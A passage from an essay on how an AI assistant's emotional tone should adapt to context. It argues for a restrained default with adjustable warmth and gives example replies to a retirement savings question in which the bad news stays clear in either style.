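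Simo wrote that most people need both empathy and directness, and want one assistant that adapts to the context, with more empathy on health or relationships and more directness on searches and copywriting. Choosing a tone by topic is a start, but it isn't enough, because every version of the savings question is about the same topic and each warrants a different feeling. Similarly, a question about health may come from a frightened patient or from a student revising for an exam.

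A reasonable compromise is a fairly restrained default that responds to the facts and to any feelings the user expresses, with settings for people who want more or less warmth. This default suits users who never open the settings, and a slightly too reserved reply is easier to recover from than one that wrongly describes the user as panicking. This is a judgement rather than an experimental finding, and lonely or distressed users might be better off with warmer replies.

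A user's choice of style shouldn't remove the concern from bad news. In the Efficient style, the savings answer could be "Seven years, until you're 73. Many people outlive that, so check your other income." In the Friendly style, it could be "Your savings would last about seven years, so you'd be 73 when they ran out. That may be sooner than you'd like, but there's time to change the plan, and I'm happy to go through your pension with you." The second is much warmer, but both make clear that the date is a problem, and neither would make sense for someone with €480,000.
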